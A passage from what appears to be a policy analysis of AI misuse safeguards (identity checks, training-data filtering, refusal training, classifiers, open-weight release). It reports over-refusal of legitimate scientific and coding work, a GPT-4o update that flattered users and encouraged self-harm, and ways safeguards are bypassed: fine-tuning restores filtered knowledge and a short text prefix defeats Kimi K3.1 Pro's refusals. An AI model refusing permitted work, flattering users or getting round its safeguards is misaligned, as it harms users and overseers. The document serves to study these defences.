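The promises about privacy made no clear difference to what people did, as the differences between the three versions of the plain ID check were not statistically significant. In the follow-up survey reported in *User (Non-)Compliance with Age Verification* (Cranor, Lin and colleagues, 2026), participants said that they distrusted AgeGuardian or verification companies in general, feared that a leaked ID could help a fraudster, and disliked having their identity tied to what they watched. Developers may therefore persuade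 more people to complete an age check by collecting less information than by promising to protect it.

The bottom row is the closest to Anthropic's check on Claude users. With an 82 per cent refusal rate in the worked example, checking all 10 million users would cost $512 million instead of $50 million, more than five times the harm prevented. Even at this very pessimistic rate, the developer would check the riskiest 1 per cent, because that would cost about $5 million and the benefit to the developer is $8 million.

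The true refusal rate for an AI service is likely to be much lower. The participants had never heard of AgeGuardian, and by refusing they missed only some film clips. A subscriber who refuses a check from Anthropic could lose a service they pay for and perhaps depend on at work. About 84 per cent of participants came from advertisements on Reddit, so they may also have been warier of such requests than most people. The ranking of the checks seems more likely to carry over than the percentages, since participants' reasons for refusing would apply to a chatbot too.

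### Confirming a payment

Online shopping should provide a fairer comparison, because the shopper has already decided to buy something. European Union rules that took effect in 2019 require two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone, for many online payments. Regulators gave shops and banks until the end of 2020 to apply them to card purchases. Like Britain's age checks, the rules covered competing sellers at the same time, so a shopper could not easily avoid them by switching to another European shop.

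Payment companies and consultancies have published estimates of the sales lost to this, but some of them also sell ways to reduce the losses, and independent measurements are scarce. Counting every failed confirmation as a lost sale would exaggerate the total, because some shoppers try again or use another card, and some of the people who fail are thieves the rule is meant to stop. A sound estimate would compare completed purchases for similar orders with and without the extra step, and count fraud separately.

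The design of the rules is more informative for AI than any figure for lost sales. Although the legal requirement applied to everyone, regulators chose to allow exemptions from the check for many small payments and for payments that the bank or payment company judges to be low-risk.

### What AI companies have revealed

In a rare case of a developer removing friction, OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without an account in April 2024. It had required one since releasing ChatGPT in 2022. The company said it wanted to make AI easier to try. It also added content filters that blocked a wider range of requests and answers for people who were not logged in, and it kept features such as saved conversations for account holders.

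Signing up takes a minute or two and is far less intrusive than showing a passport, yet OpenAI evidently thought the requirement deterred enough people to be worth removing. It gave up some ability to follow one person's behaviour over time and relied more on judging what each person typed. Most newcomers were better off, because they would notice a registration form but might never encounter the stricter filter. The company has not published how many people the change brought in, and the effect cannot be estimated from ChatGPT's later growth because the product also gained better models and many new features.

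Anthropic added friction when it introduced identity checks for some Claude users. When the checks attracted public attention in April 2026, users complained about handing over their documents and said that rival services asked for none, although OpenAI also makes occasional checks. Customers who wrongly believe that a rival has no checks have as much reason to leave as if it were true.

Angry posts are poor evidence of how many customers left. People who accept an identity check without fuss rarely write about it, some who threaten to cancel never do, and others cancel without telling anyone. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many people abandon a check, cancel afterwards or decide not to sign up because of one. Total revenue would not reveal these losses either, because the checks reach so few accounts that even a high refusal rate would barely affect it.

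Anthropic could use its own records to estimate how many customers it loses by asking for identification. If it gives accounts a risk score and asks for identification above some threshold, it could compare how many accounts just above and just below the threshold were still paying three months later. The two groups should be nearly alike except for the check, so the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the loss.

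## Filtering dangerous material out of training data

Many people abandon identity checks halfway through, but filtering training data gives customers no steps to complete. The filter in the worked example was worth buying, but the example assumed that it prevented as much harm as checking everyone's identity and that no customer missed the deleted material. Whether those assumptions are realistic depends on the subject and on how much the developer deletes.

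### How a filter works

A developer first chooses a subject and collects documents typical of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose biology that is close to what someone making a biological weapon would need to know but harmless enough to study openly. They started from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had already selected for this purpose.

The training data for a modern model contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, so the developer needs a way to clear most of them with little computation. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list technical terms from the papers, then searched every document for them. In the main stage of training, about 92 per cent of documents passed this search and needed no further review.

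The rest can go to a classifier, which filters by the meaning of a passage as well as its vocabulary. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens. Both this advice and a document explaining how to create a pathogen contain a word on the list, but the classifier labels the advice harmless and removes only the document.

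The developer also has to decide how cautiously to filter. O'Brien and colleagues usually removed a document if the classifier gave it more than about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. When they raised the cut-off to 50 per cent, the filter removed only 0.94 per cent of documents in the main stage of training, compared with 8.42 per cent when they used the word search alone. Most of the documents that the word search flagged were therefore probably harmless.

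Deleting so much biology could leave the model knowing too little ordinary science. To limit this, the team replaced some of the deleted documents with others that the word search had flagged but the classifier had judged safe. The last step is to train the model, then test it for the knowledge it should lack and for general ability. This requires a comparison model trained the same way on unfiltered data, because a low score could otherwise mean only that the model was weak.

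### What *Deep Ignorance* found

The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. The "strong" filter deleted every document the word search caught. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage of training, but in a shorter final stage with more specialised text, it used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the word search had caught.

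The team measured dangerous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. But always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
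|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, choices shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge across 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four tests of general ability | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did little better than guessing when they could not compare the possible answers, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when they could. Some of that remaining advantage may come from test-taking tricks, but the filter may also have missed some of the knowledge.

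Filtering seems to have made no clear difference to general ability. The average score was higher with the weak filter than with no filter, but almost all of the gain came from one reading test, where the score rose from 47 to 54 per cent. Without that test, the averages would be 59.2 per cent with the weak filter and 59.0 per cent with no filter.

Filtering also took little computation. The most demanding version added 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training, and about two thirds of that went on preparing examples for the classifier. The computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so filtering the same text for a model ten times as large would add less than 0.1 per cent. These figures exclude staff time.

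### Resistance to fine-tuning

The most impressive result is how well filtering holds up when people download a model and try to put the missing knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers over about 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models learned some of the material but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier protections, which developers add after training, had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

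One of those protections is circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own internal processing of dangerous material. It performed about as well as filtering until someone fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning on even harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

However, the 10,000-step attack took only 17 hours on two specialised processors, which someone could probably rent for around a hundred dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expected the right documents to be harder to obtain than the computing power, and noted that the question sets and collections of papers they had borrowed cost more than $200,000 to create. But an attacker would not need to match that work exactly, and the papers came from a public database. It is uncertain how much expertise an attacker would need to assemble truly dangerous material.

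Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, but that a model needs no rare knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. If so, filtering would do little against harassment or fraudulent emails, which mostly need ordinary language skills.

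### When someone supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use information supplied in a request. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. A user could likewise paste a document into the request, and a model with a search tool could find the document itself.

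Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the researchers fine-tuned these models and then supplied the summary, none of the protections worked.

For a hosted service, this weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when serving trusted users. The filter would protect the general service, and only specialists would have to prove their identity. A developer could not enforce this restriction on a downloaded model.

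In 2025 the team thought that search tools added little danger, because a person who could give a model the right document could also read it. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, had changed his mind by autumn 2026. He wrote that filtering alone was insufficient for open-weight models and that his paper had made filtering look better than it was. He pointed out that he could already write code but still gained a great deal from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock. Similarly, an attacker who had all the right papers might still gain a lot from a model that could interpret them, plan the work and fix mistakes.

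O'Brien also worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and called for more research on protections that survive fine-tuning. One commenter replied that they had gone from pessimism about filtering to optimism. Another, who had seen little from open-weight developers on the subject, asked which companies he meant.

The optimistic view is easier to defend for hosted models, where the developer can also inspect requests, restrict searches and prevent unauthorised fine-tuning. On these models, filtering would mainly limit the damage if one of those safeguards failed. For open-weight models, O'Brien's later view seems more convincing, because an attacker can both fine-tune the model and supply it with documents, and the developer cannot intervene.

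### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic tested filtering on its own models at about the same time. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model that would have been too expensive to run on the whole dataset. The researchers instead used a much smaller classifier that they had fine-tuned for the task.

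The filter reduced the model's score on questions about dangerous material from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent. This removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss in general knowledge, programming or prose. The unfiltered model had little of this dangerous knowledge, so the result may be a poor guide to more capable models. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

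The researchers found that a filter can do well in tests and still fail in practice. When they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to double-check what the small classifier had flagged, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of dangerous material than one trained without a filter. Sonnet had done well on artificial test documents, which may not have resembled the real training data closely enough. A developer may therefore have to train a model to find out whether its filter works.

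OpenAI's evidence on filtering is less favourable. The company filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, reusing filters from GPT-4o (OpenAI, *gpt-oss*). It also roughly halved the data from several biology collections, according to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

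Halving a collection is much milder than removing it, and trillions of tokens of training data may still contain the same facts many times. The two models may also have differed in ways other than their biology data. The result is therefore good evidence that a modest reduction achieves little, but weaker evidence against thorough filtering.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested more thorough removal, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They hid individual medical words and phrases but left the surrounding text. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered models with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when they deleted whole documents instead.

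The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion weights. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover the missing knowledge. The more precise method still slightly reduced performance in general biology, the related subject that Rathi and Radford wanted to preserve.

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had not relied on filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only information closely related to these weapons had relatively small effects, and he expected those effects to matter even less as models did more of their own research. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it effective would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. Anthropic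 preferred classifiers that check requests and answers, because it could update them when people found new ways around them.

O'Brien replied that Wei had left out details needed to judge this, such as how sophisticated the filter was and whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones about biology. He said that replacing documents in his own project had avoided most of the damage to ordinary biological knowledge.

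If Wei's account is right, Anthropic's choice complicates the claim that developers favour safeguards users do not notice. The company passed over a narrow filter, which hardly any customer would have noticed, because it prevented too little harm. It chose classifiers that later blocked many scientists' harmless questions. A broad filter would also have hindered users, and in a way that is harder to reverse. Anthropic redrew the boundary of its biology classifier after launching Fable 5, whereas restoring deleted knowledge would have required further training.

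Outsiders can rarely check developers' accounts of their filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data but did not say precisely what they had removed or how they had tested the effect. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, attributed this secrecy to competition and concern about copyright. Customers can at least see that an identity check exists, whereas a developer can take credit for filtering even if the filter does very little.

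### When customers notice what is missing

The filter in the worked example leaves the developer $5 million better off, but that gain disappears if about 83,000 of the 10 million users leave. Even a filter with no visible interface can drive away that many users if it makes the product worse at a task they often use it for.

Few users would notice if a developer filtered pathogen biology out of the training data, but those who did might be doing valuable work, such as developing vaccines. The developer could train a second model for them on the deleted material, or perhaps keep sensitive knowledge in a removable part of a single model.

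Computer security is much harder to separate from what ordinary customers want. A keyword filter for security terms would also remove guides to passwords, memory errors and database queries, which programmers need to write safe software. A good classifier could pick out instructions for attacks, but a capable model might work out much of the missing material from what remained. Programming is also among the most profitable uses of AI, so even a small loss of programming ability could be expensive.

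Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has nevertheless reported filtering training data to limit the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. O'Brien thinks separating attack knowledge from ordinary programming is worth studying, partly because he had also expected biology to be difficult.

Users noticed the effects of an early filter on the training data of an image generator. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, after using an automatic filter to remove sexual images from its training data. Users soon complained that the model was bad at drawing people. Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and about two weeks later it released version 2.1, which it had trained further using a less strict filter.

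Some of the complaints arose because Stability AI had also replaced the component that interprets the written description, and the new one was worse at imitating named artists. The reaction therefore does not show the effect of filtering alone. Users could also easily return to earlier versions, because Stability AI had published their weights, and many kept using them. This competition from its own older models gave the company a strong reason to loosen the filter quickly.

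### Restricting the data instead of deleting it

Deleting a document from training data does not stop someone else from fine-tuning a model on it. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that fine-tuning cheaply restored abilities that filtering was meant to keep out of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences. They found that the restored abilities were still too unreliable to be easily misused.

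Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling access to the most hazardous biological data before AI developers can collect it. They divide data into five levels by how much it could help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The lowest level contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous.

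Approved scientists would work with the most sensitive data in a secure computing environment. They would run their programs there and take away only results that had passed a check, as medical researchers already do with some patient records. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when rapid sharing could save lives.

The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues would inconvenience a small group of specialists but not ordinary AI customers. It could also make filtered open-weight models harder to corrupt, because attackers would find less material suitable for fine-tuning them. But it covers only newly created data, so material that is already public would remain available. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn the dangerous abilities from large amounts of less sensitive data.

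## Refusals and automated filters on requests

Even careful filtering of training data will probably leave a model able to provide information that some people should not have. The developer can train the model to decline certain requests, place a separate classifier between the model and the user, or do both. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

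### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful requests and pairs each with a suitable refusal. It also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything. Training adjusts the weights until the model tends to respond to similar requests in the same way. Usually people or another AI model then compare several replies to the same request, and the developer trains the model towards the replies they prefer. If they mark down harmful answers more heavily than needless refusals, the model becomes more cautious.

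Training a model to refuse certain requests produces a tendency spread across its weights, not a list of banned subjects that an engineer could edit. This training adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. However, the developer cannot make the model more cautious about one subject without training it again, which may change its behaviour on others.

A classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company built one for each. Its researchers first wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow. The rules permit recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. The researchers used Claude to turn the rules into many example requests and answers in several languages and styles, and trained the classifiers on these. They also included harmless requests so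 that the classifiers would learn not to block them.

A classifier typically gives each text a score, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. The developer can move the threshold or retrain the classifier without changing the main model, but it has to pay to run the classifier on every request.

### One request through both safeguards

Suppose a scientist at a vaccine company asks a model how to grow larger quantities of a virus. The question is routine for her, because making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against.

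If the developer relies on refusal training, whether she gets an answer depends on her question and anything she has said about her work. The model might answer when she mentions a vaccine and refuse when she doesn't.

Classifiers add a separate check on the request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a very small classifier, called a probe, examines the calculations inside the model as it processes the exchange. This adds little computation because the model does those calculations anyway. If the probe finds something suspicious, a larger classifier examines the question and answer together, since the same answer can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another.

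On Anthropic's Fable 5, her question would probably trigger the classifier, because the company treats virology as dual-use. As of August 2026, the system would then send the question to Opus 5, a less capable model, and tell her so. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and might refuse to answer. Someone who typed the same words but wanted the virus for a weapon would get the same treatment.

### Thresholds and rare attackers

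Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026 with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, it warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The rarer harmful requests are, the more legitimate requests a filter blocks for each harmful one it stops. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches every harmful request but wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it will block one harmful request and about 500 legitimate ones. To block no more than one legitimate request for each harmful one, the filter would have to reduce that 0.5 per cent to 0.001 per cent.

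The same problem affects any search for something rare. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) describes it for censors who filter internet traffic. If their error rate is at least as high as the share of traffic they are looking for, much or even nearly all of what they block will be innocent.

Real filters also miss some harmful requests. The table below uses invented error rates for 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful.

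| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5,000 | 83 |
| Medium | 80 | 50,000 | 625 |
| Low | 95 | 500,000 | 5,263 |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks another 450,000 legitimate ones, or 30,000 for each harmful request stopped. If each wrongly blocked request costs the developer 50 cents in lost business, stopping one harmful request costs $15,000. A developer that bears 10 per cent of the harm, as in the earlier example, would choose the low threshold only if the average harmful request did more than $150,000 of damage. Damage that large is plausible for pathogens but not for most fraudulent emails, so a developer should be willing to set a much lower threshold for biology.

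### What developers have measured

Anthropic's prototype classifiers refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation to be practical. The version Anthropic described in February 2025 raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. The new version also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of attempts to evade the safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent, though no such system is completely reliable.

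*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor system, acknowledges that refusals and added computation made the first version less practical to deploy. The successor wrongly refused only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests during a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic estimated that it added about 1 per cent to computation. At that refusal rate, if 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the system would wrongly block about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one.

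Most of the improvement came from checking requests in two stages. Developers can tolerate many false alarms from the probe, because the user sees nothing unless the larger classifier agrees. If the probe flagged 5 per cent of harmless exchanges and the larger classifier wrongly blocked 1 per cent of those, the combined error rate would be 0.05 per cent. The larger classifier, which needs more computation, would also run on only a small fraction of the traffic. The finished system uses a fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every exchange.

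As with Fable 5, the average understates the burden on specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the first system, reports that the system wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of questions in a general chemistry test but 26.05 per cent in a much harder, graduate-level one. If a classifier wrongly blocked 26 per cent of questions in a field that made up 0.85 per cent of traffic, and blocked nothing else, its overall error rate would be only 0.22 per cent.

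Some systems are also much better than others at telling harmful material from harmless. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave Claude models biological sequences to screen for hazards and recorded how often they refused. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 per cent of the toxins but only 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. A developer can therefore sometimes refuse far fewer harmless requests while giving up little protection.

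Developers do not always use better classifiers to reduce friction, however. The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a system aimed at a narrow set of weapons-related subjects. Five months after publishing it, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that covered cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry. These triggered far more often. The company said the alternative was to delay the launch by weeks or months while it developed more precise ones. The broad classifiers annoyed many scientists, but launching with them made more commercial sense than having no product to sell.

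### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

Anthropic reduced the cost of each mistake by passing flagged requests to a less capable model, a practice it calls fallback. If this cuts the business lost per mistake from 50 cents to 10 cents, the low threshold in the example above would be worthwhile if the average harmful request did more than $30,000 of damage, instead of $150,000. But fallback also gives malicious users an answer, so it is safe only if the weaker model cannot help them much.

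Anthropic has since extended the practice to cheaper models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes security requests such as writing exploits to Opus 4.8, and dual-use biology requests to Opus 5. The classifiers read files and search results as well as what the user types, so a document can trigger a switch even when the question is harmless. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the classifiers may flag it again if the text that triggered the switch is still there. Businesses that connect their own software to the model get a refusal instead of a switch unless they have set up a fallback model.

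Anthropic also charges users for some categories of request that it blocks before the model produces any output, including those that trigger its biology classifier. It says these are the categories in which it makes the fewest mistakes. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, which implies that its mistakes are more common there.

The effect on programmers can be substantial. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, although the tasks did not involve attacking computers. When independent organisations tested the original Fable 5, every task on one benchmark, ProgramBench, triggered the fallback. Neither benchmark is a sample of everyday programming.

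Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split between the public and approved organisations.

### Why better classifiers are not enough

Many false refusals happen because a classifier mistakes a harmless question for a harmful one. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes on chemistry questions at the same level of protection. Even a classifier that interpreted every question correctly could not distinguish an engineer from a thief when both request the same exploit.

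Medical research poses the same dual-use problem. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A question about those components reads the same whether the person asking wants to make a medicine or a poison.

Users can explain why they are asking, but they can also lie. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for an exploit is a criminal, and 60 per cent of the professionals but only 20 per cent of the criminals say they have permission to test the system. Among the people who say so, about one in 3,000 is a criminal, so the statement is useful evidence. Once criminals learn that it works, they will all say it, and the share rises to about one in 600. People who claim permission are then more likely to be criminals than the average person asking, because many professionals do not mention it. Wybitul would rather rely on verified information,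 and thinks it would be simpler to give this to a classifier than to build it into the model's training.

In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that because intent is often ambiguous, restrictions meant to prevent harm "have historically created friction for good-faith work" in computer security. It also warned that developers and security professionals might still run into its safeguards while it adjusted them. OpenAI had a reason to draw attention to the problem, since it was announcing a scheme to give trusted users easier access. It did not say how many people the restrictions had affected.

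By August 2026, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution for its biology classifier with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology.

However, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The update helped customers with everyday questions most, but it did not help the vaccine scientist, because the classifier had correctly flagged her question as being on a subject that Anthropic was unwilling to open to everyone.

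### Sorting biological questions

A developer has to decide which questions are dangerous before it can train a classifier or decide who needs approval. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to do this for biology. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions, and reviewers had to agree on each one before the team included it.

| Group | Questions | Examples | Recommended treatment |
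|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Obtaining dangerous live pathogens | Remove from training data and refuse, except for specially vetted safety testers |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | General methods for engineering viruses; measuring quantities of a pathogen | Answer only verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related biology | 144 | Ordinary laboratory techniques; widely known facts about risky subjects | Answer everyone |

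The team asked each of 52 models every question ten times. If a developer's filter didn't block the request, three smaller AI models usually voted on whether the reply contained the substance of what the question asked for. The team treated each model as serving the general public, so refusing was the correct response to questions in the first two groups.

The models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the 398 restricted questions. Most answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless ones, but the most cautious models wrongly refused more of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most restricted questions, also refused 23.7 per cent of the harmless ones. These mistakes were concentrated in subjects close to the boundary between harmless and restricted questions. The team had deliberately included many such questions, so a typical biology student would probably be refused less often.

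More protection did not always mean more false refusals. Between the team's tests in May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted questions rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. Filters outside the model accounted for none of its refusals in May and almost all of them in July, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a classifier. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent. A single test of a hosted model's safeguards may therefore soon be out of date.

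A model can also score highly while obstructing legitimate users. One that refused all 398 restricted questions would get full marks, even though it would turn away every legitimate virologist who asked one of the 149 questions in the middle group. Marshall and colleagues want verified scientists to get answers to those questions, but they acknowledge that people could share their login details.

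The scores measure how often a model answers, not how dangerous its answers are. Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if it was wrong, and they tested only single questions in English. Even so, the gap between hosted and open-weight models is large, and no open-weight model refused more than 47.1 per cent of the restricted questions.

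## Publishing model weights when access cannot be controlled afterwards

A developer that publishes its model's weights has less reason to perfect the model's refusals, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The developer can still choose what the model learns and decide whether, when and to whom to release the weights, but once copies are circulating, it has almost no control over who uses them.

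### What publication does to each safeguard

Suppose the thief from the earlier example downloads a model and runs it on a rented computer. The developer doesn't know he exists, so it cannot check his identity, limit his requests, read his conversations or close his account. Some developers publish a classifier alongside the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable it.

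Refusals take a little more work to remove, but the thief may not need to remove them himself. Casper and colleagues note that others have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Publication also makes mistakes permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

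The size of the largest models gives some protection. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion weights and can run on two powerful Apple desktop computers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion and, at one byte per weight, would need at least six of those computers. Many people will therefore use such models through a hosting company, which can run classifiers, keep logs and verify its customers. But each host decides which checks to run, and a customer who dislikes one host's checks can get the identical model from another. Seven outside services offered Muse Spark Open at its launch. In the cost model above, having other hosts to choose from would raise d, the share of users who leave because of a check.

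### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own apps and hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3, released that July, with much more training. Most of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

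According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the text used at an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the general programming tasks.

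Moonshot measured the effect with its own unpublished test, based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program with its defences switched on. It passes if it makes the program run code of the model's choice within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

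| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker can also make more attempts. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the published model would succeed on about 42 per cent of single attempts, and allowing five attempts instead of three would raise its score above the unfiltered version's. In practice, the model would probably fail some tasks however many attempts it got, so extra attempts would help less than this calculation implies.

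Moonshot's test may be fairly easy, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are. K3 managed to run code of its choice a third of the time on that test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, reports that K3 never did so on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, whereas the most capable American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Running both versions of K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would better show how much ability the cuts removed.

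The filtering also started late. *Deep Ignorance* filtered data from the first stage of training, but K3.1 Pro began as K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This defence has some merit, because a thief who can already get equally good help elsewhere gains little from one more model. But the limit rises every time a competitor releases a stronger model, so over time it could permit almost any level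 of hacking ability.

The comparison with closed models is also misleading if the thief cannot use the closed models' full abilities. UK AISI and CAISI measured the American models' abilities with safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. A downloaded model that solves 81 per cent of the tasks and never refuses may be more useful to the thief than a stronger model that blocks requests for exploits.

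The weights appeared roughly on schedule. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Four days later Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, published a test of the model's refusals for the research organisation FAR.AI. The model helped with only 0.3 per cent of direct requests about chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers added the same short piece of text each time, without any fine-tuning, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 per cent.

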